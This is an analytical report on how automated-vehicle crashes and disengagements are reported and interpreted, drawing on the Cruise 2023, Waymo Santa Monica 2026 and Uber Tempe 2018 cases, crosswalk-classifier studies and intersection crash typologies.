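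In *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024), at a US Department of Transportation research centre, sorted the causes of disengagements. A disengagement occurs when a test vehicle leaves automated mode because the technology fails or the driver takes over. In the 14,778 Californian reports they used, from 2022 and 2023, human drivers initiated 86 percent of the disengagements, sometimes only out of caution.

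The three researchers asked which system function had fallen short. Prediction of what other road users will do next accounted for 24 percent of the reports with a known cause. Planning accounted for 21 percent, perception and general system problems for 17 percent each, control for 11 percent and localisation for 9 percent. Factors outside the system, including illegal manoeuvres and poor behaviour by other road users, accounted for about 1 percent.

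Companies point to the other party in more than four out of five crash reports, but hardly mention other people's mistakes in their disengagement reports. This is partly because the two kinds of report cover different events. A crash report may describe someone hitting a stationary automated car, while a disengagement report may describe a clumsy lane change that the safety driver corrected. The 1 percent figure for outside factors in disengagement reports also depends on which companies file the most. Apple submitted 73 percent of the 2022 reports and 49 percent of those for 2023, and companies reuse the same wording many times. If each distinct description is counted once, the share for outside factors rises to about 11 percent.

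The rest of the gap comes from the difference between asking who was at fault and asking what the system got wrong. If a cyclist swerved into a robotaxi's lane without looking and the vehicle braked too late, someone coding fault would name the cyclist, while Khan and colleagues would probably record an error in predicting the cyclist's path. Both can be right, but the second answer is more useful to an engineer who wants to prevent the next crash. Nobody can identify that error from a crash narrative that gives only the movements of the two parties. The centre planned to build a similar typology for crashes from the California and federal reports, but the method would work only if those reports contained more about the system's decisions.

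Companies also use discretion in disengagement reports. According to Khan and colleagues, Waymo simulated what would have happened without the human's intervention and disregarded the disengagements in which nothing bad would have followed.

### The case for trusting the operators

One good answer to the suspicion that operators write reports in their own favour is that they risk legal penalties for untruthful ones. As Alam and colleagues note, a company representative had to certify California's form under penalty of perjury, and the federal order carries civil penalties for untruthful reports. Private drivers seldom risk such serious penalties when they describe a minor collision to an insurer.

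Automated vehicles also carry cameras and other sensors that record the crash. The operator can read the vehicle's speed and the moment it braked from a log, whereas a human driver has to rely on memory and may not have been looking. Filing a false report is also risky, because a regulator who obtains the recording can compare it with the report.

The low reporting threshold is another advantage because it captures minor crashes that police records often miss. Teoh and colleagues judged 78 percent of their 736 crashes too slight for a reasonable person to report to the police. They also cite a federal estimate that more than half of American crashes in 2019, and about a third of those with injuries, were not reported to police. Waymo reports many trivial collisions, so it is not hiding every embarrassing one. It calculates that 43 percent of its federally reported collisions, excluding those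 with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, changed the vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour.

The main comparisons with human drivers do not depend on fault. Waymo counts its crashes regardless of who caused them, so a biased account of blame would not change its published crash rates. An account that understated an injury could still affect those rates.

For these reasons, operators are unlikely to invent facts, especially ones that a sensor measures. But a narrative can be accurate in every sentence and still omit the most important fact. For most crashes, the operator's account may also be the only one. The federal records mentioned police involvement in 68 percent of the crashes that Teoh and colleagues considered clearly police-reportable, and in 16 percent of those they considered too minor. In two serious cases, investigators went beyond the operator's account, which allows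 a partial test of such accounts.

### San Francisco, October 2023: the missing second half

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian at an intersection in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise vehicle. The Cruise vehicle braked, hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. Cruise later recalled the software in its 950 vehicles, saying that the system had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, which caused the vehicle to pull over.

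Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging. When the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, it said that the video Cruise showed officials the day after the crash ended when the vehicle first stopped. The DMV said it learned from another government agency that the vehicle had moved again, and received the full recording ten days after that meeting. Cruise disputed this, saying it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that employees had meant regulators to learn of the dragging from the video and never mentioned it themselves, and that poor internet connections had interrupted the video at some meetings.

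A year later, in September 2024, NHTSA announced that Cruise had "failed to fully report crash involving pedestrian" and had agreed to pay $1.5 million under a consent order. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and it agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. By then the company had stopped driverless operation, and in December General Motors ended its funding of the robotaxi business. Semafor lists the reporting discrepancies among the factors in that decision.

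A researcher coding Cruise's first account would have recorded contact with the pedestrian, another car as the first to strike her, and little or no contribution from the Cruise vehicle. That coding may well be fair for the first impact. But the Cruise vehicle's contribution came afterwards, and a dataset that stops at the moment of impact can't record it. The researcher could not have detected the omission from the account alone, because what it did include was consistent.

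The case supports both sides of the argument about trusting operators' reports. The vehicle's cameras recorded the dragging, and the recording exposed the omission. Cruise faced legal penalties, and losing its permits hurt it far more than the fines. But the threat of those penalties had not prevented the omission, which came to light after a crash that badly injured the victim and drew intense public attention. One case is not enough to estimate how often reports of minor crashes leave something out.

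### Santa Monica, January 2026: two accounts of a school street

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. Waymo contacted NHTSA the same day and filed its federal report on 28 January, the five-day deadline. It published its own account, *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the same week. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, released its preliminary findings, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), in March.

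| Point | Waymo | NTSB, preliminary |
|---|---|---|
| Speed before braking | About 17 mph | 17 mph |
| Speed at contact | Under 6 mph | Not given |
| Where the child came from | From behind a tall SUV | From a car in a queue of five, crossing between it and an SUV ahead |
| Setting | No school in the blog post or the federal narrative | School zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone |
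| Injury | Minor, in the federal report | Minor, with no medical transport |
| Could a human have done better? | An attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph | No finding |

The accounts mostly agree on the points that both cover. Waymo's federal report was better than the first information from the police, who put the crash at 7:40 and reported no injuries, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Student Involved in Low-Speed Collision with Waymo Autonomous Vehicle*. Waymo's report puts the crash at 8:28 and includes the minor injuries, a detail against the company's interest.

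The NTSB's account differs from Waymo's federal narrative mainly in how it describes the setting. According to the NTSB, the Waymo had just dropped off a passenger at the stop sign in front of the school and turned left into the street where the crash happened. Cars had queued in the opposite lane, and the girl got out of the fifth. Waymo's narrative describes a pedestrian emerging from behind an SUV on a street with stopped traffic. That is enough to establish who moved into whom, but it omits the most important facts for judging whether the vehicle should already have been going more slowly.

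NHTSA wrote in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the document that opened its investigation, that the child had run from behind a double-parked SUV. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) attributes that description to Waymo. The NTSB, which had video from the school and the vehicle, instead describes a queue of cars at a stop sign. The difference matters because a line of parents' cars outside a school at drop-off time is a stronger warning that a child may step out than a single double-parked car.

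The coded fields can mislead as well. Platform Aeronaut's copy of the federal report on the Santa Monica crash lists the speed as 6 miles per hour, which is roughly the speed at impact, after hard braking. The vehicle was traveling at 17 miles per hour when it began to brake, but a study that sorted crashes by this field would place it among the collisions at 6 to 10 miles per hour.

### Would a better driver have avoided the child?

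Waymo's figure of 14 miles per hour comes from a simulated driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". Waymo fitted the model to human near-crashes in which the driver was looking at the hazard (Kusano 2023). No real driver looks at the road all the time, so in one respect this is a demanding standard. If the figures are right, the advantage was considerable. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so a car at 14 miles per hour carries more than five times as much as one at 6.

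The comparison, however, assumes that both drivers approach at the same speed, and it measures how soon each would brake. If both braked at 7 metres per second squared, a hard stop on dry asphalt, the human would only have to brake about 0.3 seconds later to account for the whole difference between 14 and 6 miles per hour. The model can support a claim that the Waymo reacted faster than an attentive person would have, but it does not test whether that person would have been driving at 17 miles per hour beside a school queue.

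Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated vehicle safety, argues in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful and competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of the school drop-off or taken another route, and so would never have needed a panic stop. He points out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but worse safety records. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he makes the same point about companies that call a crash physically unavoidable and so imply that it was not their fault.

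By Waymo's numbers, the car slowed from 17 to 6 miles per hour before it hit the girl. Under constant braking, the distance a car needs to slow down is proportional to the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds. Slowing from 17 to 6 miles per hour takes 17² − 6² = 253 units of distance, and stopping completely from 15 takes 15² = 225. So a car that approached two miles per hour slower and braked equally hard from the same spot would have stopped just short of the point of impact. The girl came from the car's left and was hit near its right headlight, so she had almost cleared its path, and a slower car would also have given her more time. The speeds are rounded and real braking is not constant, so this result is suggestive at most.

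The vehicle's speed before braking, 17 miles per hour, was within the 25 mile-per-hour limit where the crash happened. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the vehicle was probably exceeding the 15 mile-per-hour limit in the zone it had just left. It may have been, but the NTSB does not give its speed at the zone boundary, and it could have been within the limit there, though the timing is tight. A car leaving the zone at exactly 15 could reach 17 in about 14 feet of ordinary acceleration and slow to 6 in another 12 feet of hard braking. That leaves about 14 of the 40 feet between the boundary and the crash, or half a second, for the system to detect the child and apply the brakes.

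Another defence does not depend on Waymo's model. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Riggs, an academic at the University of San Francisco, observes that Waymos keep to the speed limit, unlike many people driving through school zones, and that a faster car would have hurt the child more. This is a fair reply to a comparison with typical drivers, but Koopman compares the Waymo with a careful driver, which is closer to the standard in NHTSA's investigation. The agency is examining whether the vehicle showed "appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the children nearby, and how it behaved after the impact.

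In June 2026 Waymo announced a new simulated driver, the Reference Driver, that could address part of the dispute. NIEON models when a human might react to a threat, while the Reference Driver also models how a competent driver anticipates risk and stays out of conflicts (Waymo, 2026). *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) sets out the research behind it. Four of the paper's seven authors work at Waymo, but the company has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can test the model.

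Waymo's announcement includes no result for Santa Monica. A useful simulation would include the queue of cars and begin when the vehicle pulled away from the school, so that the model would determine the approach speed. If the simulated driver also reached the spot at 17 miles per hour, Koopman's objection would be much weaker. Both federal investigations were still open when *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026) appeared that month, and the NTSB's findings were still preliminary in September.

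## Crashes at and near crosswalks

According to the first police account, the girl a Waymo hit in Santa Monica was outside a crosswalk, which in California affects who had to give way. Kutela, Das and Dadashova identified crosswalks as among the key predictors that a crash involved a pedestrian, cyclist or scooter rider. Later papers have repeated this finding in terms that suggest crosswalks are dangerous, which the analysis could not have shown.

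### Marked, unmarked and mid-block crossings

Section 275 of the California Vehicle Code defines two kinds of crosswalk. A marked crosswalk is any part of the road where lines or other surface markings clearly show a pedestrian crossing. An unmarked crosswalk is the unpainted strip that would continue the sidewalk across an intersection where the streets meet at roughly right angles. Most corners with sidewalks therefore have crosswalks even without paint, unless the city has put up signs prohibiting crossing there.

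"Mid-block" means between intersections. Section 21106 of the Vehicle Code lets local authorities establish crosswalks there, and drivers owe the same duties at a painted mid-block crosswalk as at a painted one at a corner. Without markings, the middle of a block is not a crosswalk. Section 21950 sets the duties at crosswalks, and section 21954 sets those on the rest of the road.

| Where the person crosses | Driver's duty | Pedestrian's duty |
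|---|---|---|
| Marked crosswalk, at a corner or mid-block | Yield, take all due care and slow down as needed | Take due care; never step suddenly in front of a close vehicle |
| Unmarked crosswalk at an intersection | The same | The same |
| Anywhere else on the road | Take due care | Yield to any vehicle near enough to be an immediate hazard |

Between two neighbouring intersections that both have traffic signals, a stricter rule bars pedestrians from crossing outside a crosswalk at all, according to *AB 2147* (2022), the Senate Committee on Public Safety's analysis of a bill on jaywalking. Under the bill's rule, which is now in the code, police may stop a pedestrian for crossing in the wrong place only if a reasonably careful person would see an immediate danger of collision, though the crossing can still be unlawful without that danger.

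Drivers owe due care in every situation listed in the table, so a company can't lawfully design a vehicle on the assumption that people will cross only where they have the right of way.

Operators' narratives don't follow the legal categories closely. An employee describing a crash at an unpainted corner may well write "intersection", even if the pedestrian was legally in a crosswalk. Another may write that someone crossed "outside the crosswalk", so a program that searches for the word "crosswalk" will also find a crash that happened outside one.

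### How "crosswalk" became a key predictor

Kutela and colleagues labelled 35 of their 252 Californian crash narratives as involving a vulnerable road user, directly or indirectly. They then used software to look for words that distinguished those 35 from the rest.

They began with a text network, a diagram in which each word is a point and a line joins two words that occur together. Frequent pairs stand out, so a reader can quickly see which places and movements the operators tend to mention together. Such a network describes the narratives but doesn't test whether any word can identify a particular type of crash.

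For that, the three researchers trained text classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort new texts into groups. They first removed words such as "pedestrian", because the programs could otherwise have found most of the relevant reports from those words alone, revealing nothing about the circumstances. But this left in words that often appear alongside them, such as "crosswalk". Operators seldom have a reason to mention a crosswalk unless somebody is in it or about to enter it, so the word is one of the best remaining clues that a report involved a pedestrian.

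The study compared four classifiers:

- Naive Bayes estimates how common each word is in the two groups and combines these estimates as if words occurred independently of one another.
- A support vector machine looks for the boundary that separates the two groups by the widest margin.
- A random forest builds many decision trees, each from a different sample of the data, and lets them vote.
- A neural network adjusts a web of numerical weights until its answers fit the labels.

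The researchers trained the programs on 70 percent of the reports and tested them on the remaining 75 or so. Only 14 percent of the reports involved a vulnerable road user, so a program that classified every crash as not involving one would have been right 86 percent of the time. To correct for this imbalance, the researchers used under-sampling, which discards training examples from the more common group. They also used bootstrapping, which draws repeated samples from the same reports with replacement. Bootstrapping can make results more stable, but it doesn't add new crashes to the data.

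Finally, they ranked the words by how much each contributed to the predictions of the two best classifiers, the neural network and the random forest. "Crosswalk" ranked first for the neural network and "street" for the random forest. Words for intersections, traffic signals, and turning, slowing or stopping vehicles also ranked high, and the abstract lists all of these, along with crosswalks, as key predictors.

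The random forest ranked words by how much they helped it sort the reports, so a high rank doesn't show that a word names something dangerous to pedestrians. "Street" ranked first in one list, but some operators use the word more than others, and it appears in road names as often as in accounts of the crash. "Crosswalk" reached the top of the other list by the same method. A random forest's ranking also usually doesn't show whether a word is more common in the relevant reports or in the others.

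### What one classifier's scores imply

The support vector machine found 92.3 percent of the relevant reports (its recall) but sorted only 53.3 percent of all reports correctly (its accuracy), so the high recall is misleading on its own. With about 75 test reports, these percentages would match 12 of 13 relevant reports found and 40 of 75 reports sorted correctly. If those are the counts, the model missed 1 relevant report and wrongly marked 34 of the 62 irrelevant ones as relevant.

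| | Program answered "yes" | Program answered "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable road user involved | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| None involved | 34 | 28 | 62 |
| Total | 46 | 29 | 75 |

The program found all but one of the relevant crashes, largely because it returned "yes" for 46 of the 75 reports. Only 12 of those 46 were correct, a precision of about 26 percent, compared with about 17 percent for picking reports at random. A program that always returned "no" would have been 83 percent accurate but would have found none of the relevant crashes.

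The paper's formula for "precision" is actually the formula for recall. Precision divides the correct "yes" answers by all the "yes" answers, here 12 by 46. Recall divides them by all the relevant reports, here 12 by 13. Any figure computed with the printed formula would not count the false alarms, so readers can easily miss them.

Under-sampling probably produced many of those false alarms. If 13 of the 35 relevant reports were in the test set, 22 remained for training, and a fully balanced training set would have held 22 reports of each kind. A program trained on an even mixture classifies reports as if half of them involved a vulnerable road user, but only about one in six did in the test set.

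The published rankings come from the other two classifiers, so the support vector machine's poor precision doesn't directly affect them. But all four classifiers were trained on the same small group of relevant narratives, so a few operators' writing habits could change a word's rank.

Classifiers of this kind are useful for sorting reports, whether or not crosswalks are dangerous. A person who read only the 46 flagged reports would find 12 of the 13 relevant ones and skip 29 others. That could be a worthwhile saving, because the IIHS researchers who coded the federal narratives by hand call their method unsustainable as deployments grow.

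### From a useful word to a supposed danger

The finding changed as other researchers restated it. Deshmukh, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A systematic review of safety-critical scenarios*, drew on 39 papers about automated vehicles and vulnerable road users. In summarizing Kutela's study, they call crosswalks, intersections and traffic signals "key factors". Palit et al. describe the crashes as having "positive relationships" with crosswalks at intersections and with signals. Both phrases are close to the original, but someone who reads only the later versions will naturally assume that crosswalks are a cause of the crashes.

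The classifiers used only crash reports. They compared crashes that involved a pedestrian, cyclist or scooter rider with crashes that didn't. The data left out the far more common occasions on which an automated vehicle met someone at a crosswalk and nothing happened. The ranking can therefore help to determine whether a given crash involved a vulnerable road user, but not how likely a crash is when someone is crossing at a particular place.

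People cross mostly at crosswalks, so crashes with people crossing would cluster there even if crosswalks were the safest places to cross. A 1970s study in San Diego found about six times as many pedestrian collisions in marked crosswalks as in unmarked ones, according to a leaflet from the City of Fairfield, California. After the researchers adjusted for how many people used each kind, the ratio fell to about two, which implies that marked crosswalks had about three times as many users. The markings may not be the cause of the remaining difference, because people who choose marked crosswalks may differ from those who don't.

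The Californian reports have a further problem. Most of Kutela's indirect cases arose while the automated vehicle was yielding to a pedestrian, and an operator would mention a crosswalk to explain such a stop. The word "crosswalk" may therefore partly indicate crashes in which the automated vehicle obeyed the law and no vehicle hit the pedestrian. "Slowing" and "stopping" could rank high for the same reason.

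Crosswalks can merit attention even if each crossing there is fairly safe, because a city that wants to prevent as many crashes as possible should look first at the places where most of them happen. That is a good reason to count crashes by location. A word ranking doesn't provide that count, so someone would have to read the narratives and record where each person was crossing.

An estimate of risk would divide crashes by exposure, here the number of encounters between an automated vehicle and someone crossing. To compare crosswalks with the rest of the road, a researcher would need the number of crashes and encounters in each. To compare automated vehicles with human drivers at crosswalks, the researcher would need the same numbers for human drivers on similar streets, at similar speeds and hours. The researcher would also have to count direct contacts separately from collisions behind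 a yielding vehicle. Automated vehicles detect and track the people around them, so their operators could probably count encounters, but none appears to publish a count by type of crossing.

### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian where the system did not expect one

Many pedestrians who die on the road were crossing where or when the law forbids it. In his 2021 message vetoing an earlier jaywalking bill, quoted by the Senate Committee on Public Safety, California's governor attributed 63 percent of the state's fatal pedestrian crashes over five years to pedestrians' own violations. That share may be too high, since pedestrians who died can't dispute the driver's account. Still, a vehicle designed to expect people only at crosswalks would be badly prepared for some of the most dangerous encounters.

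On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated vehicle that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road. The car was a modified Volvo SUV with its automated system on and an employee at the wheel. The nearest crosswalks were 380 feet away in one direction and 2,700 feet in the other. The median had signs telling people to use the crosswalks, but it also had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath. The NTSB investigated and published the system's record of the last seconds before the crash.

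| Seconds before impact | What the system took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, though partly in the SUV's lane |
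| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the SUV's path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time, but two design choices combined to make the software's predictions of her movement fail. First, Uber's software predicted movement partly from an object's past positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. Second, it relied on typical goals. An object in a traffic lane that it classified as a vehicle or a bicycle would usually get the goal of travelling along that lane, but a pedestrian away from a crosswalk got no explicit goal. The software could still predict a mid-block crossing from someone's observed speed, but only while it continued to classify that person as a pedestrian.

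The system never recognised this woman as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this, and the wrong predictions, to her crossing where there was no crosswalk and to a design that made no allowance for "jaywalking pedestrians". The rule about goals can't have been the whole problem, since it applied only to objects the system had already identified as pedestrians. But without her past positions, the system depended on assumptions about how things usually move on a road, and those didn't include a person walking across the middle of a block.

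With a better prediction, the SUV could have stopped in time. Based on the speeds in the NTSB's table, it was about 165 feet from the point of impact when the system first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before the crash. Braking at about 5 metres per second squared, below the system's limit of 7, would have stopped it within that distance, even with the force building up gradually. The system did not recognise the danger until 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid her within its braking limits, and the SUV hit her at 39 miles per hour. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second, to guard against false alarms, and not to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

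The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, and the investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Contributing factors included Uber's poor assessment of risk, its weak supervision of operators, and the impaired pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber later changed the software so that it kept an object's past positions after reclassifying it and braked to reduce the severity of a crash it couldn't avoid.

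The weakness did not show up in earlier crash records. Uber's test vehicles had been in 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode since September 2016. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, and in two more a passer-by vandalised it. None involved a test car striking a pedestrian. The stretch of road also had no recorded pedestrian injuries in ten years, although a count after the crash found 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists there in one day. A nearby concert probably inflated that count. Neither of the main collections of reports includes the death, because it happened outside California and three years before the federal order.

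The Tempe crash is evidence about one developmental system from 2018. In Santa Monica in 2026, by contrast, a Waymo detected a child mid-block and braked hard before hitting her. KQED reported that this was the second contact between a Waymo and a child in the federal records.

### Noe Valley, 2026: a dispute without a crash

Most failures to yield end without contact, so they leave no crash report. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a two-year-old girl fell while crossing Sanchez Street with her father in San Francisco's Noe Valley on a Friday morning at the end of August 2026. The father said he saw a Waymo pull away from a stop sign as his daughter stumbled, and he ran forward with her stroller to put himself between them. The car stopped about 13 feet away. He believes she could easily have died. Waymo replied that the car had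 detected them both and had stopped before he pushed the stroller in front of it.

The two accounts differ on the order of events, and the 13-foot gap is compatible with either. The father said that the car seemed to have detected them and was showing its signal for yielding to pedestrians, but he didn't wait to find out whether it would stop. The vehicle's log could probably show which order is correct, but no rule requires Waymo to publish it, because a near miss is not a reportable crash. California's new reports of hard braking probably wouldn't cover the incident either, since they leave out roads with low speed limits and Sanchez Street is one of the city's "Slow Streets" for walking and cycling.

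The family complained about the incident to Waymo, the police, the city's 311 line and two elected officials, and the father said that a passenger in the car had reported it too. It also appears in an international database of AI incidents, where OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Deployment Raises Safety Concerns After Near-Miss in San Francisco* (2026) says the car "narrowly avoided hitting a toddler". An AI system wrote that summary, which presents the father's view of a disputed event as fact. Researchers who used entries like this instead of crash reports could include near misses, but they would no longer have physical contact as a standard of evidence.

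Complaints to regulators have the same strengths and weaknesses. The California DMV received more than 200 about driverless cars in 2023, according to NBC News' *Crossing guards say driverless cars nearly hit them in crosswalks*. Of these, 62 concerned safety in crosswalks, and nearly all of those described near misses. By comparison, Teoh and colleagues found 39 contacts with pedestrians nationwide over three and a half years. Complaints evidently include many events that crash reports omit. But they are unverified, and their number depends on how many people know where to complain and how they feel about driverless cars. About a quarter of the 2023 complaints involved Waymo, and most of the others involved Cruise.

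More recent complaints concern Waymo's much larger service. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation of hundreds of alleged incidents, including failures to yield to pedestrians and close calls with schoolchildren, crossing guards and wheelchair users. Waymo replied that such incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. That may well be true, but neither the complaints nor the number of rides shows how often Waymo's cars failed to yield to people at crosswalks. Arizona legislators proposed a bill requiring companies to report near misses, but it failed.

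*Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that in late 2024 Washington Post journalist Geoffrey Fowler filmed himself at a marked crosswalk near his home in San Francisco and recorded more than a dozen Waymos failing to yield in one week. He had stepped onto the painted crossing, so section 21950 clearly required drivers to yield. Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk* reports that the road has a 35 mph speed limit and that human drivers also passed him. The recordings are good evidence that Waymo's cars of that time could repeatedly break the rule at one difficult crossing. Comparing them with human drivers would require counting both kinds of vehicle at the same spot, including those that stopped.

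Accounts of a crash can omit the pedestrian. Metzger reported that a Waymo had been yielding to a pedestrian when a driver rear-ended it in Denver in August 2026. In her article on Noe Valley, Maxwell cites CBS News on what seems to be the same crash, and describes an unoccupied Waymo that suddenly stopped in the middle of the street and set off a chain reaction among three other cars. Her account doesn't mention a pedestrian, so a classifier that used only that account would miss the pedestrian's presence.

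### Studies of who gives way

*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) reports an experiment on yielding in which 27 people each crossed in front of an autonomous vehicle 20 times. The study treats a crossing as a game of chicken, in which each side prefers to go first but both lose badly if neither yields. Pedestrians went first in 57 percent of the contested encounters and the vehicle in 43 percent. In about a quarter of these encounters, the pedestrian slowed down immediately. The vehicle hit nobody, though the experimenters made three emergency stops.

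Volunteers who know they are in an experiment may take more or fewer chances than they would on a street. The study does show that people don't simply defer to an automated vehicle, so how many conflicts it has will depend partly on how they come to treat it. If pedestrians learn that robotaxis nearly always stop, more of them may step out in front of one, and conflicts could become more common without any change in the driving.

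*Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) compares pedestrians' encounters with automated and human-driven vehicles. It counts a pedestrian as yielding when the person slowed or stepped back while the vehicle continued with little braking. Pedestrians yielded in 46 percent of avoidance events with automated vehicles and 37 percent of those with human-driven vehicles. The mix of speeds may explain much of this gap, because when the vehicle was moving fast and the pedestrian slowly, pedestrians yielded slightly less often to automated vehicles (74 percent) than to human-driven ones (78 percent). The figures come from a modelling study of dangerous encounters, so they aren't yielding rates for ordinary traffic.

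*Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* (Elayan and Kontar, 2025) uses recordings from 12 overhead cameras at four intersections with signals in Washington, D.C. The data contain 28 automated-vehicle identifiers, half of them with complete paths. Some of these may be repeated passes by the same car. Every automated vehicle followed the same sequence of left turns, so the results apply only to that manoeuvre. The description of the data doesn't give the vehicles' level of automation.

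The two researchers used two common measures of closeness, and automated vehicles did better than human drivers on one and worse on the other. Time to collision is the distance between two road users divided by the speed at which they are closing. If a car is 12 metres from a pedestrian and closing at 4 metres per second, the time to collision is 3 seconds. Automated vehicles generally kept this time longer than human drivers did, and they braked earlier and more smoothly. Post-encroachment time is the time between the first and second road user reaching the place where their paths come closest. On average, each automated vehicle had more of these gaps under 5 seconds than a human-driven one. Automated vehicles seem to have approached people more cautiously and then passed sooner before or after them. Five seconds is a high threshold, so many of those gaps may have been harmless.

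Elayan and Kontar also looked for hesitation, which they defined as a pedestrian who was walking, slowed down and then sped up again while a turning vehicle was within 15 metres. They found 14 cases with human drivers and 9 with automated vehicles. They point out that nine is a lot for so few automated vehicles, but the comparison doesn't give a rate because it leaves out the pedestrians who met each kind of vehicle without hesitating. In several of the nine cases, the pedestrian slowed even though the vehicle made no sudden movement. The researchers suggest that people take visible slowing near the stop line as a sign that a vehicle will yield, and that an automated vehicle's smooth approach may not give them that sign. If Waymo's account is right, something similar may have happened in Noe Valley, where the car may have detected the child and been about to stop without her father being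 able to tell.

In 15 further cases, an automated vehicle entered a crosswalk while someone was still moving through it. The paper treats these as possible breaches of the duty to yield, which it takes to mean that drivers should generally wait until the person has left the crosswalk. California's section 21950 requires a driver to yield the right of way and take due care, but it doesn't expressly require an empty crosswalk. The paper's count would include a car that passed well behind someone who had nearly reached the far kerb, as well as one that cut across in front of them.

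## Intersections and turning movements

The automated vehicles in Elayan and Kontar's recordings were all turning left at intersections, which requires a driver to watch other traffic and people crossing at the same time. Crash reports also highlight intersections, but the results seem to conflict. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison conclude that intersections are much harder for automated vehicles than for human drivers, while Waymo reports 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than in its human benchmark. Much of the disagreement arises because "intersection" can mean the place where a crash happened or the movements that led to it.

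### A place and a type of conflict

Studies count a crash as happening at an intersection if it occurs inside the junction, and most also include crashes on the approach. In a narrower sense, an intersection crash is one between road users whose paths cross, such as when a car turns left in front of oncoming traffic. A rear-end collision with a car waiting at a red light fits only the broader definition, because the two cars' paths don't cross.

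Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios*, classified the same Californian reports by both location and movement. They studied 322 two-party crashes from April 2018 to January 2024 in which the automated vehicle was in autonomous mode. Of these, 199 (62 percent) were in intersection areas, with 165 on the approaches and 34 in the centre of the junction. They also sorted the crashes using NHTSA's pre-crash typology, which defines 36 scenarios by how the parties were moving. Only 17 crashes (5 percent) fitted any of the six scenarios in which vehicles cross paths at an intersection, while 191 were rear-end crashes.

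The same files therefore support both "most crashes happen at intersections" and "intersection crashes are rare". Crossing-path crashes were rare, but two in five left the automated vehicle with moderate or severe damage, compared with about one in six of all 322 crashes.

Neither figure covers crashes with pedestrians or cyclists, because the typology puts those in separate scenarios. Li and colleagues found 20 crashes with cyclists and one with a pedestrian in their 322 reports. This total of 21 is further evidence that Alam and colleagues' count of 18 is too low, since Alam and colleagues' larger set of reports should include nearly all of the 322.

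Waymo similarly sorts each crash into one of 11 types, including "vehicle-to-vehicle intersection". Crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists each have a separate type, as do front-to-rear crashes. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), Kusano and colleagues adapted these types from typologies built for human crash databases. If a Waymo hits a pedestrian in a crosswalk at an intersection, the crash is classified as "pedestrian". The 96 percent reduction in vehicle-to-vehicle intersection crashes therefore doesn't directly measure crashes with pedestrians or cyclists, at intersections or elsewhere.

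Other datasets combine groups that Waymo separates. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes a crash-type field that has a category for pedestrians but puts collisions with cyclists and scooters under "Multiple Vehicle Collision". A count of crashes between cars based on that field would therefore include crashes with cyclists.

### How many crashes happen at intersections

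*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021) is the oldest of the larger counts and reports the highest share of crashes at intersections, 73 percent, including those at the ends of ramps. It covers 168 Californian crashes from 2015 to 2019 in which the automation was on until the crash or shortly before it. Typically, the automated vehicle stopped and then somebody hit it. The vehicle was stopped in 41 percent of the crashes, slowing in 10 percent and turning in 12 percent.

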